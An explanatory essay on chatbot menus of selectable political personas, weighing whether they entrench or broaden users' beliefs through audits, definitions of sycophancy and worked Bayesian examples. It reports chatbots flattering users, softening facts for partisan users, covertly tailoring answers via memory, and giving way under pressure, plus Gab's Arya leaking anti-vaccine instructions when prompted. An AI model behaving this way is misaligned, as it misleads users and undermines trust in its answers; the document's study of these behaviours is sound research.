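# Do menus of selectable AI viewpoints entrench or broaden users' beliefs?

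## What a viewpoint menu is and why it might backfire

A viewpoint menu is a chatbot interface that lets the user choose which political or philosophical standpoint the chatbot answers from. Someone who asks about rent control, for example, could choose to get an answer from a socialist, a libertarian or a social conservative. Each option is a persona, which is a character or standpoint that a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, is instructed to adopt. An agreeing persona takes the same stance on the question as the user, and an opposing persona contradicts it. The default answer is the one the chatbot gives if the user doesn't choose a persona.

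Supporters of menus hope to make political slant visible and show people how others think. Critics expect users to pick whichever persona agrees with them. Chatbots are already known to be prone to sycophancy, or telling users what they seem to want to hear at the expense of accuracy or candour. Critics think a menu would let users choose to receive the same kind of answers.

### How one model answers from several standpoints

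A company can offer several viewpoints using a single model. The chatbot's operator places written instructions, called the system prompt, before each conversation, and users normally don't see them. The model produces its reply by continuing the instructions, the conversation so far and the newest question, so changing the instructions changes the reply. When a user picks the libertarian viewpoint, the software swaps in a paragraph telling the model to answer as a libertarian would, perhaps with a reading list, and sends the same question to the same model.

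*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which a detailed description of a character was enough to override a model's default manner. It also cites evidence from 2024 that the character drifts in long conversations, significantly so after about eight turns. Newer models may stay in character for longer. If they don't, a user who argues with a libertarian character for half an hour could end up talking to something close to the default assistant.

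The operator can also control what the model reads. Many chatbots search the web and write from the pages they find, and an operator can restrict that search to chosen outlets. Truth Search, the chatbot of the conservative social network Truth Social, seems to work this way. In the autumn of 2025, Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave it and six other chatbots two political quizzes, asking each question three times. Truth Search cited only a few outlets, all of them conservative, but still scored as liberal on both quizzes. For a question about public funding of broadcasters, it cited one article on public broadcasting, along with others about the Chinese Communist Party and Trump at the United Nations.

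Political quizzes are a crude measure, as the Brookings researchers admit. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had moved clearly to the right on one quiz but came out as an "establishment liberal" on the other. Still, a menu that changed only the reading list might not give users the viewpoints named on its labels.

### Hall's prototype and his three designs

*Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* (2025) describes a working menu built by Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford. A user of his web app types a political question and first gets a neutral answer. This answer comes from Google's Gemini, which receives the question along with instructions based on the system prompts that govern how Claude, Grok and OpenAI's models handle politics. The user can then choose from five personas, including a libertarian and a MAGA persona. Hall created them by changing the prompt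 to include short instructions about each standpoint and a list of recommended sources. A reader asked in the comments why there was no old-school Republican, social democrat or Green.

Hall calls the app "a bit janky". It is a demonstration and not an experiment, and he lists as an open question whether people end up better informed when they choose a slant explicitly. He also sketches three ways of building the idea into a commercial chatbot:

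- An invitation after the answer. The chatbot replies as usual, then offers a deeper analysis by a persona with a declared point of view.
- Side-by-side answers. The chatbot gives replies from different political standpoints at once, and the user does not have to choose between them.
- A persona chosen in advance. The user picks a standpoint from what Hall calls a marketplace before any political conversation starts.

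Side-by-side answers show users opposing views whether or not they want to see them, while users who choose a persona in advance could go months without seeing any. Hall himself wonders whether such users would end up in echo chambers or forget what they had picked.

Somebody also has to write the personas. Hall, who discloses consulting income from Meta, thinks companies may be uncomfortable doing it, because a respectful persona can easily turn into a caricature. They could ask political groups to help write and approve their own personas, open a marketplace to any group and then rank the entries, or write the personas in-house from the published texts and speeches of well-known politicians. The choice matters because a user who looks for the other side's view and finds a caricature will mostly conclude that the other side is silly.

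### Products that come close

Gab, a far-right social network, launched a menu of sorts in early 2024. Users of Gab AI could choose from 91 characters, including versions of Adolf Hitler, Donald Trump and the Unabomber Ted Kaczynski, according to Gilbert in *Gab's Racist AI Chatbots Have Been Instructed to Deny the Holocaust*. When given the right prompts, the default character, Arya, listed its instructions, which included "You are against vaccines."

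In December 2025, Dataconomy's software directory entry *Gab AI* still described a wide array of historical and fictional characters. By then, Arya had become almost reliably partisan. In the Brookings tests, it gave conservative answers to almost every question and rated Democrats at 20 out of 100 and Republicans at 70, but its three attempts did not match on 42.5% of the questions. The researchers attribute its partisanship to fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), though written instructions like the ones Gilbert quoted could produce much the same pattern.

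Grok, by contrast, has a default voice that its owner adjusts for everybody. In July 2025 it gave misinformation and disinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the response idiotic, and the next day he released a version that answered "sub-replacement fertility rates" instead, without users having chosen either opinion.

DepolarizingGPT is the closest match to Hall's side-by-side design. David Rozado, a data scientist, and Steve McIntosh, a co-founder of the Institute for Cultural Evolution, built it to give a left-wing answer, a right-wing answer and a "depolarizing" answer to every prompt. McIntosh presented it as a response to fears that AI would polarise Americans as social media had. In the latest change on record, which McIntosh announced in an undated notice, *Announcing an Update to DepolarizingGPT*, the depolarizing answer moved to GPT-4o, a model now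 several generations old. He suggests using the chatbot for balanced discussion, debate practice or fun.

Ghosh and colleagues want more interfaces of this kind, with several personas visible together or a control to show and hide them. They also complain that researchers mostly judge such systems by automated scores or expert ratings and seldom study the people who use them.

### Why anyone wants a menu

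Many users do not experience the default answer as neutral. Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the replies. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the replies as left-leaning. Raters saw about four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's, which were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Rozado also presented research at a Hoover Institution conference showing that many popular models consistently took left-of-centre positions.

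These models date from early 2025, and an accurate answer can look partisan to someone who dislikes it. But a company that wants trust has to care about that perception too. Instructing a model to be neutral did improve its ratings, yet Hall told Harrison that neutrality can quietly favour the status quo, which is itself a slant. If every default annoys somebody, one alternative is to offer several models with different politics. Hall said this "lowers the stakes", since no company would then be dictating values to everyone. In the same interview Hall, the proposal's best-known advocate, raised a worry that its critics share, asking whether it is good or bad for people to choose an AI for its values and then hear only what they already believe.

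Hall also wants to avoid covert personalisation, the alternative he sees coming. A chatbot would infer the user's politics from past conversations and fit its answers to them without telling anyone.

### The American rule on slant that users ask for

US federal purchasing rules give the idea some support. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It allows agency heads to buy only language models that satisfy two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Under the neutrality principle, developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, except where the user has asked for such a judgment or can readily see it. Trump also directed that vendors be allowed to meet the order's transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the model's system prompt.

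The Office of Management and Budget turned the order into instructions for agencies on 11 December 2025, when its director, Vought (2025), published *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* as memorandum M-26-04. The memorandum kept the exception word for word and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. It lapses two years after issue unless the director decides otherwise.

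Neither text mentions menus, but on a plain reading both allow them, because a user who picks a persona labelled "conservative" has asked for the slant and can see it. Covert personalisation is harder to reconcile with the texts, because the user has not asked for a slant and can't easily notice one. Hall reads the guidance as encouraging developers to infer what users want, which seems a stretch because Vought wrote nothing about inference.

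The rules cover models that the government buys. They neither require nor forbid a menu in a chatbot for the public, and Trump's order includes a line about being hesitant to regulate the private market. Both the order and the memorandum remained in force in December 2026, though agencies have applied them differently. In May 2026 the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) repeated the exception and gave contracting officers a clause to insert, with termination as a possible penalty. On 20 October the Pentagon's head of pricing and contracting told buyers that compliance is mandatory and sent them template language, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

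The General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of much of the government, was less strict. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes how its new contract clause took effect on 19 October without the ban on partisan judgments and with little left of the phrase "unbiased AI principles". Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" towards factual answers, and the government may test their models for "unsolicited ideological content". The word "unsolicited" preserves the earlier distinction between slant that a user requested and slant that the user did not. The wording could still change because a formal rulemaking has to follow, as the law firm Wiley noted in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

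### What "entrench" and "broaden" can mean

Both words cover several outcomes, and it is easy to quote a study of one as if it had measured another. Take a tenant who puts her support for rent control at 70 on a scale from 0 to 100. A conversation with a chatbot could change any of these:

- Her position, which is the 70 itself.
- Her extremity, the distance from the midpoint of 50, so 20 points. A swing from 70 to 30 is a huge change of position and no change of extremity at all.
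- Her certainty: how sure she is of the 70, and how much evidence it would take to shift her.
- Her knowledge of the other case, for instance whether she can state the best argument against rent control in words its opponents would accept.
- Her feeling towards those opponents. Political scientists call the gap between warmth towards one's own side and warmth towards the other affective polarisation.

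Entrenchment means a view becomes more extreme, more certain, or harder to change with evidence. Broadening means learning more of the opposing case, describing opponents more accurately, or holding a view more provisionally.

Broadening and entrenchment can happen together. Suppose the tenant spends an hour with a persona that argues the landlords' side well. She learns a lot about housing supply and likes landlords slightly better, but she moves from 70 to 75 because the best objection turned out weaker than she had feared. An agreeing persona that was frank about the costs of rent control might instead leave her at 70 but less sure of her position.

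Holding an extreme view isn't necessarily a fault, either. Someone who rates her agreement that smoking causes cancer at 98 out of 100 doesn't need a chatbot to moderate her view. Researchers have good reason to use extremity as a measure because it is convenient, but an increase isn't always harmful.

### Four premises and a reply

The worry about menus sounds like a single claim, but it needs four things to be true:

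1. Users mostly pick personas that agree with them.
2. The persona they pick gives them one-sided agreement.
3. Agreement of that sort hardens belief.
4. The realistic alternative would have done better.

The argument fails if any of these premises is false. Users who consult the opposing persona out of curiosity, or to rehearse for an argument, count against premise 1. A conservative persona that gave conservatives unprompted evidence against their views would undercut premise 2. Premise 3 is doubtful if hearing a view again does little to change people who already hold it.

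Premise 4 is the easiest to forget. Without the menu, a user might read a default answer whose slant she cannot see, or a covertly personalised one, or she might have given up on the mainstream chatbots and gone to Arya. Critics who picture menu users in an echo chamber tend to assume that the same people would otherwise read something balanced.

People usually state this worry without spelling out its premises. The Brookings researchers, for example, write that training alternative models to lean conservative will "further polarize an already siloed information ecosystem". They may be right, but their quizzes measured how chatbots answer, not what users choose or come to believe. The evidence therefore bears on premise 2 but not on the other three.

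The case for menus is that they make disagreement easier to find. With an ordinary chatbot, users have to think to ask for other views and know which ones exist. A menu lets them see another view with one click, and even the labels they don't click remind them that other people would answer differently. Hall cites John Stuart Mill, who held that a person who knows only their own side of a case knows little even of that. Ghosh and colleagues add that hearing several voices makes users compare answers themselves, which they don't have to do when a single confident voice gives them a finished answer. All of this depends on people clicking, and Hall concedes that it is unclear how often they would do so with his invitation design.

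### How much agreement a menu can afford

Some simple arithmetic shows how the two sides of the argument meet. Let *s* be the share of sessions that go to agreeing personas. Let *a* be the average change in a user's extremity after such a session, and *o* the average change after any other session, whether the user picked an opposing persona or stayed with the default answer. The average change per session is then

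*s*·*a* + (1 − *s*)·*o*

Premise 1 is about *s*, and premises 2 and 3 together are about *a*. The menu's defenders base their hopes largely on *o*.

In an invented example, an agreeing session pushes users outwards by 1 point on the 100-point scale (*a* = +1) and any other session draws them inwards by 4 (*o* = −4). The average change per session is *s* − 4(1 − *s*), or 5*s* − 4. This is zero at *s* = 0.8, so users could choose agreement four times out of five with no net change in extremity. At 90% agreement the average session adds half a point of extremity, and at 60% it removes one point.

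Even if most people choose agreement, the menu could still moderate their views on average, provided dissent has a strong enough effect when they do meet it. If dissent is weaker, a smaller share of people choosing agreement is enough to cancel its benefit. With *o* at −1 instead of −4, the break-even share drops to one half. If an opposing persona is so irritating that it makes people more extreme, *o* turns positive and choosing that persona more often won't help. If agreement has no effect, *a* is zero and choosing it does no harm. The same calculation works for certainty, knowledge or warmth, each with its own values, and a menu may improve one and worsen another.

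The average can hide people who never hear dissent. If 100 users each choose an opposing persona in one session out of five, the invented values give each of them no net drift. If 80 users always choose agreement and 20 always choose opposition, the share *s* is still 0.8 and the average drift is still zero, but the 80 are drifting outwards, and the opposite drift of the other 20 doesn't help them.

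The menu's effect should be compared with that of the chatbot's default answer rather than with zero, because people without a menu still use chatbots and the default answer changes their views too. If *d* is the average change in extremity from the default answer, the menu does better only when *s*·*a* + (1 − *s*)·*o* is lower than *d*. If the default answer makes people one point less extreme, *s* must be below 0.6, and a menu that causes no average change does worse than the default. If the default answer flatters people and makes them half a point more extreme, the menu does better whenever *s* is below 0.9.

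## Whether a chosen agreeing persona is a sycophant

A conservative user who picks the conservative persona gets a conservative answer. Critics would call this sycophancy that the user has agreed to, though people who buy a conservative magazine get much the same thing, and the magazine is rarely accused of flattering them. Whether the charge is fair depends on how sycophancy is defined, and researchers define it in several ways.

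### What the word covers

In ancient Athens, a sycophant was someone who made false accusations for personal advantage (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, 2025). The word now means someone who flatters insincerely to win a favour. A language model has no favour to gain. It learns to flatter in training, because developers reward answers that people approve of, and people tend to approve of agreement.

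*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) gives the popular definition of sycophancy, which is that a model puts the user's beliefs ahead of the truth. That works for questions with a right answer. If a user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the chatbot changes its answer to agree, it has been sycophantic. The definition works less well for rent control, because whether a city should adopt it depends partly on how much someone cares about current tenants compared with future ones.

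*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as affirming the user in a way that reduces "epistemic integrity, independent reasoning, or appropriate correction", dropping the requirement of a factual error. Warmth and genuine agreement are not sycophantic by themselves. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts agreement as sycophantic when the model echoes a claim that contradicts the answer it would otherwise have given.

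With a menu, "otherwise" could refer to the default answer or to what the same persona would tell a user whose politics it didn't know. Under the first reading, almost every agreeing persona is a sycophant, since personas are meant to depart from the default. Under the second, agreement alone doesn't show that a persona is sycophantic. The second reading seems right for opinions, because the user asked for that standpoint. It can't be the standard for facts, since picking a conservative persona doesn't change how many non-citizens voted in 2020.

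Sycophancy can be tested by having two users with opposite views ask the same persona the same question. If the persona's stance moves towards the view of whoever is asking, and neither user has offered a new argument, it is sycophantic on that question. Its factual claims must fit the evidence, whichever persona is chosen and whatever the user believes. A persona is also sycophantic if it drops or softens a fact because the people who pick it would dislike it.

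### Advocacy, personalisation and simulation

Advocacy and personalisation can also produce agreement. An advocate argues for an assigned side whoever is listening, as when a union spokeswoman argues for higher wages to both workers and employers. Personalisation fits an answer to the individual and can leave its stance unchanged. For example, a chatbot can explain rent control with examples from the user's city. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots with long-term memory, treats personalisation as sycophancy when pleasing the user takes priority over objectivity or accuracy.

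A simulation portrays how members of a group would answer, and is judged by whether they would recognise themselves in it. A faithful simulation repeats the group's mistakes, which an honest advocate for the group would leave out. Menu designers have to decide whether they are offering a simulation or an advocate, because "what libertarians think about vaccines" and "a libertarian's advice about vaccines" call for different answers.

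| Behaviour | What sets the stance | If the user switches sides | Treatment of unwelcome facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The user's view | The stance follows | Hides or softens them |
| Advocacy | The assigned side | The stance stays | Concedes them, then argues on |
| Personalisation | Anything; only the presentation fits the user | The stance stays | Same facts, different examples |
| Simulation | The group's real views | The stance stays | Repeats the group's beliefs, true or false |

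### What a label and a click can settle

An agreeing persona can still be a sycophant when the user knowingly chose it. A menu seems to have two advantages over ordinary sycophancy, since the label discloses the slant and the user consents to it by clicking. Both matter, but they address concerns about deception and don't show that the persona is candid.

A more telling test is whether the persona keeps the same stance with different users and concedes facts against its own side. Anyone with two accounts can ask the socialist persona about rent control, once as a landlord and once as a tenant, and then ask in both conversations for the best evidence against the policy. An advocate should make the same case both times and give the same honest answer to the follow-up.

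An agreeing persona should also mention the most important contrary facts without waiting to be asked. A barrister can leave those facts to opposing counsel, but when one persona answers alone, no one else will supply them. This duty is somewhat weaker when the menu shows several personas' answers side by side.

### What users get without a menu

In *AI Pandering* (2026), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues had a language model play users with five political identities, from far left to far right. These simulated users argued with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety, never stating their ideology. The chatbots converged on the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations.

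The researchers call their estimates a ceiling because the simulated users signalled their politics more clearly than most people do. They also instructed those users to win the argument and let them decide when they had won. ChatGPT was running GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Some of the positions were also easy to accept, so a chatbot could agree with them without flattering the user. For example, a far-right user held that people have a right to question official medical claims, and a liberal user held that medical professionals should judge vaccine safety.

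The answers to factual questions are harder to explain away. After each conversation, Bisbee and colleagues had the simulated user ask whether many illegal immigrants voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT answered with a plain "no" about 60–70% of the time for far-right users and more than 85% of the time for centrists and liberals. Asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, it said no to practically everyone, so it seems to have adapted its answers to the user's politics where it had room to hedge.

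The effect is much smaller in real accounts. Just before the 2026 midterm elections, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension submitted election questions to each person's account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Repeating the questions let the researchers allow for ordinary variation between answers to the same question.

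CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that memory moved answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations (SD, the usual spread of scores). An answer with memory and one without differed by 0.12 SD more than two answers without memory did, or roughly 0.1 points on a seven-point scale of slant. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, and the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. These figures are preliminary and may miss some tailoring, since a model often has access to a user's name and rough location even when memory is off.

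A tenth of a point is tiny, and nobody could notice it within one conversation, so nobody could have meaningfully agreed to it.

The systems on sale in 2026 differ a lot. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, September 2026) covers 7,500 conversations with six of them. Scripted users revealed a randomly assigned view through small talk, asked a question such as whether abortion should be legal, and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two AI judges scored the replies on abortion from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

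- GPT-5.5 nearly always took a position, averaging 8.40 for strongly liberal users and 4.82 for strongly conservative ones.
- Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and almost never did so for anyone else.
- DeepSeek V4 Flash mostly declined, but the positions it did take ran from 0.09 for strong conservatives to 8.21 for strong liberals.
- Gemma 4, from Google, declined all 900 times.

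All six systems leaned towards the user on whether pineapple belongs on pizza. None of them softened its condemnation of Nazism for a sympathetic user. Four upheld the scientific consensus on climate change almost as firmly with sceptics as with believers. Gemma gave no answer to about half of the sceptics' questions, and Grok 4.3 sided outright with sceptics in roughly a quarter of its answers to them. So the systems can avoid leaning towards the user, but how much they do depends on the topic and the developer. Timoneda also points out that the rules OpenAI and Anthropic publish on political topics don't cover users whose politics the system has inferred.

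### Whether a persona holds its ground

The best evidence that an assigned standpoint doesn't stop this drift towards the user comes from *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* by Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026). They wrote 450 policy dilemmas with the help of GPT-4.1 and attached a short news item to each. The user's side of the prompt contained a political identity, a stated opinion, both or neither. They tested thirteen models and repeated everything for five of them with the model playing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing character. Three AI judges scored the answers from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

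Depending on the model, the persona accounted for 11% to 25% of the variation in an answer's position, but at most 1.3% of the variation in how far the user moved the answer. A persona therefore changes where the answer starts, but the user still moves it about as far. Suppose a user's liberal opinion moves a model's answers four points to the left. If the model's conservative persona starts at +5, the liberal user gets answers at about +1, which is barely conservative.

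Those numbers are invented, and the real effect of a user's opinion varies widely between models. In tests without a persona, the gap between answers to right-wing and left-wing opinions was 10.3 points for Llama 3.3 70B and 1.1 for Qwen3-32B. An operator could therefore improve a menu considerably by choosing a model whose answers shift little with the user's opinion.

In the same tests without a persona, answers were also less candid when the user gave an opinion. The share that left out one side's facts or arguments rose from 9% to 28%. An identity label alone raised it to 20%.

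Fu and colleagues tested single replies from fairly small or older models, and a persona might give in more over a long argument. Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, staged five-turn debates and found that models accepted more of the user's arguments as the debate went on. Their four open models were also more receptive to left-leaning users than to right-leaning ones, even when both defended the same position. Nobody seems to have checked whether this carries over to personas, but if it does, a conservative persona would give in to a liberal user faster than a liberal persona would to a conservative user.

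### Four hard cases

Suppose a user picks a conservative persona to agree with him, then argues a liberal point. An honest persona now has to disagree. If it gives way because he pushed, it is a sycophant, however conservative its first reply was. If he brings good evidence, it should concede the point but keep its standpoint. For example, it might accept his figures on evictions and still object to price controls. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) describes an "objective" persona with roughly this instruction, to hold its position unless the user offers new evidence or a valid reason.

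A persona can also resist a user's opinion for a bad reason. When Fu and colleagues labelled a user a committed conservative and had him express a left-wing opinion, two models moved almost 7 points to the right. They were apparently tailoring their answers to the label rather than to what he said. A menu could cause the same mistake if the operator stores each pick as a fact about the user's politics, which is a good reason not to store it.

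Suppose a user picks the same persona every day for a year. Each answer may be honest advocacy, but the system learns more about her over that time. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) links stored profiles of users to more sycophantic agreement, although context about the user did not have this effect on GPT 5.1. One test is to compare her answers with those a stranger picking the same persona would get. If they match, the persona isn't flattering her, though she may have built herself an echo chamber. Hall also worried that users would forget what they had picked, and a choice she made a year ago is weak evidence of what she consents to today.

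**A persona can flatter the user's reasoning while opposing the conclusion.** For example, it might tell a supporter of rent control that his argument is brilliant but his conclusion is wrong. This can be sycophancy, and choosing an opposing persona doesn't protect against it. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) measures it as the praise a contribution gets beyond what it deserves. What it deserves depends on its quality and on what one would expect from that person, so a child deserves more praise than an engineer for solving the same sum.

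Excessive praise was rare in Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies to economics questions (1.3%) but common in its replies on moral reasoning (41.9%). The moral reasoning rate was 53.9% for GPT-5.4 and 67.7% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Political arguments resemble moral reasoning more than economics questions, so personas probably have the same problem. The line between courtesy and excessive praise is blurry, though. A polite word before a disagreement is good manners, and two experienced schoolteachers agreed only moderately with the researchers about which praise was excessive.

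A user preparing for a debate might ask an AI ally for the best case for his side. A one-sided answer is what he needs, but the ally can support his side and still point out weak arguments. It becomes a sycophant if it tells him that a weak argument is strong, because he will then discover the weakness during the debate. If he asks only for a list of supporting points, the ally can leave out the objections, since he knows that the list is partial.

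### Open choice and what the user agrees to

The best argument for menus comes from the audits, which show that some chatbots already lean towards their users. The realistic choice is therefore often between a visible lean and a hidden one. A user who knows that a persona is libertarian can discount its advice accordingly and put the same question to another persona. Outsiders can also inspect the persona, provided it follows the same instructions for everyone who picks it.

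Tailoring doesn't seem to be milder when it is hidden. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, gave ChatGPT the same political views either by typing them into the custom instructions box, where users describe themselves openly, or by chatting until the memory feature had stored them. Its answers to eight other questions followed the inferred politics in similar ways under both methods. It talked more about the economy and local matters when given Republican views, and more about democracy and global matters when given Democratic ones. The study was small and tested GPT-4o, but it suggests that open and hidden tailoring differ mainly in what the user knows about the answer.

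Knowing a persona's viewpoint may affect how much a user believes what it says. In an experiment with 2,144 people in the United States, ChatGPT persuaded participants less when they saw it as politically biased (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*). But ChatGPT was correcting misconceptions that the participants held. A label showing a persona's viewpoint may not make users wary when the persona agrees with them.

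Memory shifted ChatGPT's election answers by a tenth of a standard deviation, and a persona told to argue as a conservative will presumably shift them much further. An open slant can affect the user more than a hidden one even when it wrongs her less.

Critics can reply that consenting to a slant doesn't mean consenting to its effects. A patient who agrees to an operation without hearing the risks hasn't given informed consent, and a user who clicks "conservative" has learned only which way the answers will lean. Some effects are hard to foresee. Vennemeyer and colleagues cite research in which praise from computers influenced people who recognised it as insincere. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) states in its title a drawback that few people would think of when choosing a chatbot.

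Choosing a persona for its slant isn't the same as agreeing to its effects, but this objection doesn't favour systems that infer users' views without telling them, because those users have agreed to neither. The objection also applies to every partisan newspaper, and most people don't think newspapers need their readers' formal consent. It does show that a user's choice of persona doesn't excuse everything the persona then does. The user has agreed to the direction of opinion stated on the label, but not to false statements, empty praise or a persona that gradually comes to echo the user's own views.

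### Which chosen agreement deserves the name

An agreeing persona that tells every user the same thing, admits the main facts against its side and doesn't flatter them is an advocate. If it counted as a sycophant, so would every opinion magazine. The debate ally and the faithful simulation aren't sycophants either, as long as the user knows which one is answering.

A persona is a sycophant if it gives way when the user merely insists, or if it praises weak reasoning to keep the user happy. It is also a sycophant if its operator has removed facts that customers dislike, even if its stance never changes, because the operator has designed it to please them. Gab's instruction to its character Arya to be against vaccines looks like an example, though it may simply reflect what Gab's owners believe, in which case "propaganda" is the better word.

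Evidence from Fu and colleagues suggests that writing "you are a conservative" in a system prompt is not enough to produce an advocate. The operator also has to pick a model that resists pressure and test the persona on users who disagree with it. Even an honest advocate can leave users more certain of what they already believed, so a menu free of sycophancy could still entrench users' beliefs.

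## When it is reasonable to consult a source that shares your view

Someone who consults a source that agrees with them may have a better reason than wanting reassurance. In *The value of biased information*, Calvert (1985) modelled a political decision maker who wants to choose well but has only imperfect advice. He showed that, under some reasonable conditions, such a person should choose information that agrees with their existing view, a practice called selective exposure. His result does not assume that friendly advice is easier to get or that people enjoy hearing it.

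Advice only helps if it could change what someone does. A minister who wants to build a dam learns almost nothing when a campaigner who opposes every dam objects, so she builds it anyway. If an engineer who likes dams tells her that the site is unsafe, she stops. Myers (1998) applied this idea to foreign policy in *When biased advice is a good thing*, and argued that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser gives a warning that a neutral adviser can't.

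### A worked example

A user wonders whether rent control reduced the supply of rented homes in her city. She gives a probability of 0.7 to the claim that it did (A) and 0.3 to the claim that it didn't (B). The menu offers her a libertarian persona, which leans towards A as she does, and a socialist persona, which leans towards B.

The libertarian persona always answers A when A is true. When B is true, it answers B in 40% of cases and wrongly answers A in the other 60%. Its concession rate, which is how often it gives the other side's answer when that answer is correct, is therefore 40%. The socialist persona always answers B when B is true, and concedes A in 40% of cases when A is true.

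Now imagine 100 questions like this one. If her 0.7 is well judged, A is true in 70 of them and B in 30.

The libertarian persona answers A in all 70 of the cases where A is true and in 18 of the 30 where B is true. Since 70 of its 88 "A" answers are correct, hearing "A" should raise her belief in A from 0.70 to about 0.80. It answers B in the remaining 12 cases and never does so when A is true, so hearing "B" should make her certain that B is true. If she follows its answers, she is right on 82 questions out of 100.

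The socialist persona answers B in all 30 cases where B is true, but also in 42 where A is true. Hearing "B" therefore lowers her belief in A only to 0.58, and she still thinks A is more likely. In the other 28 cases the persona answers A, and she becomes certain of A. She never changes her decision, so she is right on 70 questions, the same as if she hadn't asked.

Neutrality alone wouldn't help her either. A neutral source that is wrong 30% of the time, whichever claim is true, can lower her belief in A to 0.5 but no further, so she is still right on only 70 questions. A neutral source has to be right more than 82% of the time to beat the libertarian persona. A good chatbot's default answer may well be that accurate on a plain matter of record, and then she has no reason to prefer the agreeing persona.

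If she asks both personas, they agree on A 28 times and on B 12 times. She can be certain of those 40 answers, because one persona conceded in each case. They disagree on the other 60 questions, and her belief stays at 0.7 because disagreement is equally likely whichever claim is true. She is right on 82 questions, the same number as with the libertarian persona alone. But with the second opinion, she also knows which 40 answers are settled, which matters if she has to decide how much to stake on an answer.

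This user reasoned correctly in every session. Her belief in A rose in 88 of 100 sessions, but her average belief across all of them is still 0.70 because it fell to zero in the other 12. A researcher who measured only her certainty could easily conclude that the libertarian persona had entrenched her. Greater certainty after an agreeing answer is therefore weak evidence of harm unless the researcher also knows how informative the answer was.

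All this assumes that her 0.7 was reasonable. Suppose she is badly mistaken, and A is true in only 30 of the 100 questions. She is then right on 58 with the libertarian persona but only 30 with the socialist one, because she still won't change her mind when the socialist persona disagrees. Someone without her prior belief could have followed the socialist persona's answers and been right on 82. So an overconfident user may benefit more from a persona that shares her view than from one that opposes it, and still do much worse than she should.

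### What the concession rate changes

The 40% rate was an arbitrary choice, and most of the result depends on it. The table shows what happens to the same user at other rates.

| Concession rate | Belief in A after the agreeing persona answers A | Right with the agreeing persona | Right with the opposing persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 70% | 70% |
| 20% | 0.74 | 76% | 70% |
| 40% | 0.80 | 82% | 70% |
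| 60% | 0.85 | 88% | 72% |
| 80% | 0.92 | 94% | 86% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |

The opposing persona improves her decisions only if it concedes more than about 57% of the time. For a user who gave A a probability of 0.9, the threshold would be 89%. But personas on the same menu can concede at different rates. If the opposing persona concedes 80% of the time and the agreeing one 40%, the first user should consult the opposing one. She would then be right on 86 questions, more than she would be with the agreeing persona.

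At a rate of zero, the agreeing persona answers A whatever the facts are, so its answer carries no information. A user who knows this stays at 0.7, but one who mistakes the persona for an unbiased source with 90% accuracy rises to about 0.95. If she asks again the next day and counts the second answer as fresh evidence, she passes 0.99. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes the same error more generally, finding that even a perfectly rational person goes wrong if she mistakes examples selected to fit her hypothesis for a fair sample.

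In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated how far the error can go. A simulated user who reasons perfectly but starts out undecided on a factual question talks with a chatbot for 100 rounds. In each round she gives an opinion and the chatbot replies with one piece of evidence. She almost never became 99% sure of the false answer with an impartial chatbot, but she did in half of the conversations with a completely sycophantic one, which invented evidence when necessary. Limiting the chatbot to true facts and making the user aware of possible sycophancy each reduced the problem, but neither eliminated it.

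A label on a persona works a bit like that awareness. But Chandra and colleagues' chatbot supported whatever the user had just said, so a passing doubt could grow as the chatbot kept agreeing with it. A persona that keeps to a fixed side doesn't follow the user in this way. Real users may also discount agreement when they notice it. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that a moderately sycophantic AI made people's choices less polarised on average, and it considers such discounting as one possible explanation.

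### Sources that leave things out

The personas in the worked example are biased because they sometimes give the wrong answer, which economists call bias by commission. A source can also be biased by omission, when everything it reports is true but it reports some things more readily than others. In that case, the user should instead consult a source that disagrees with her.

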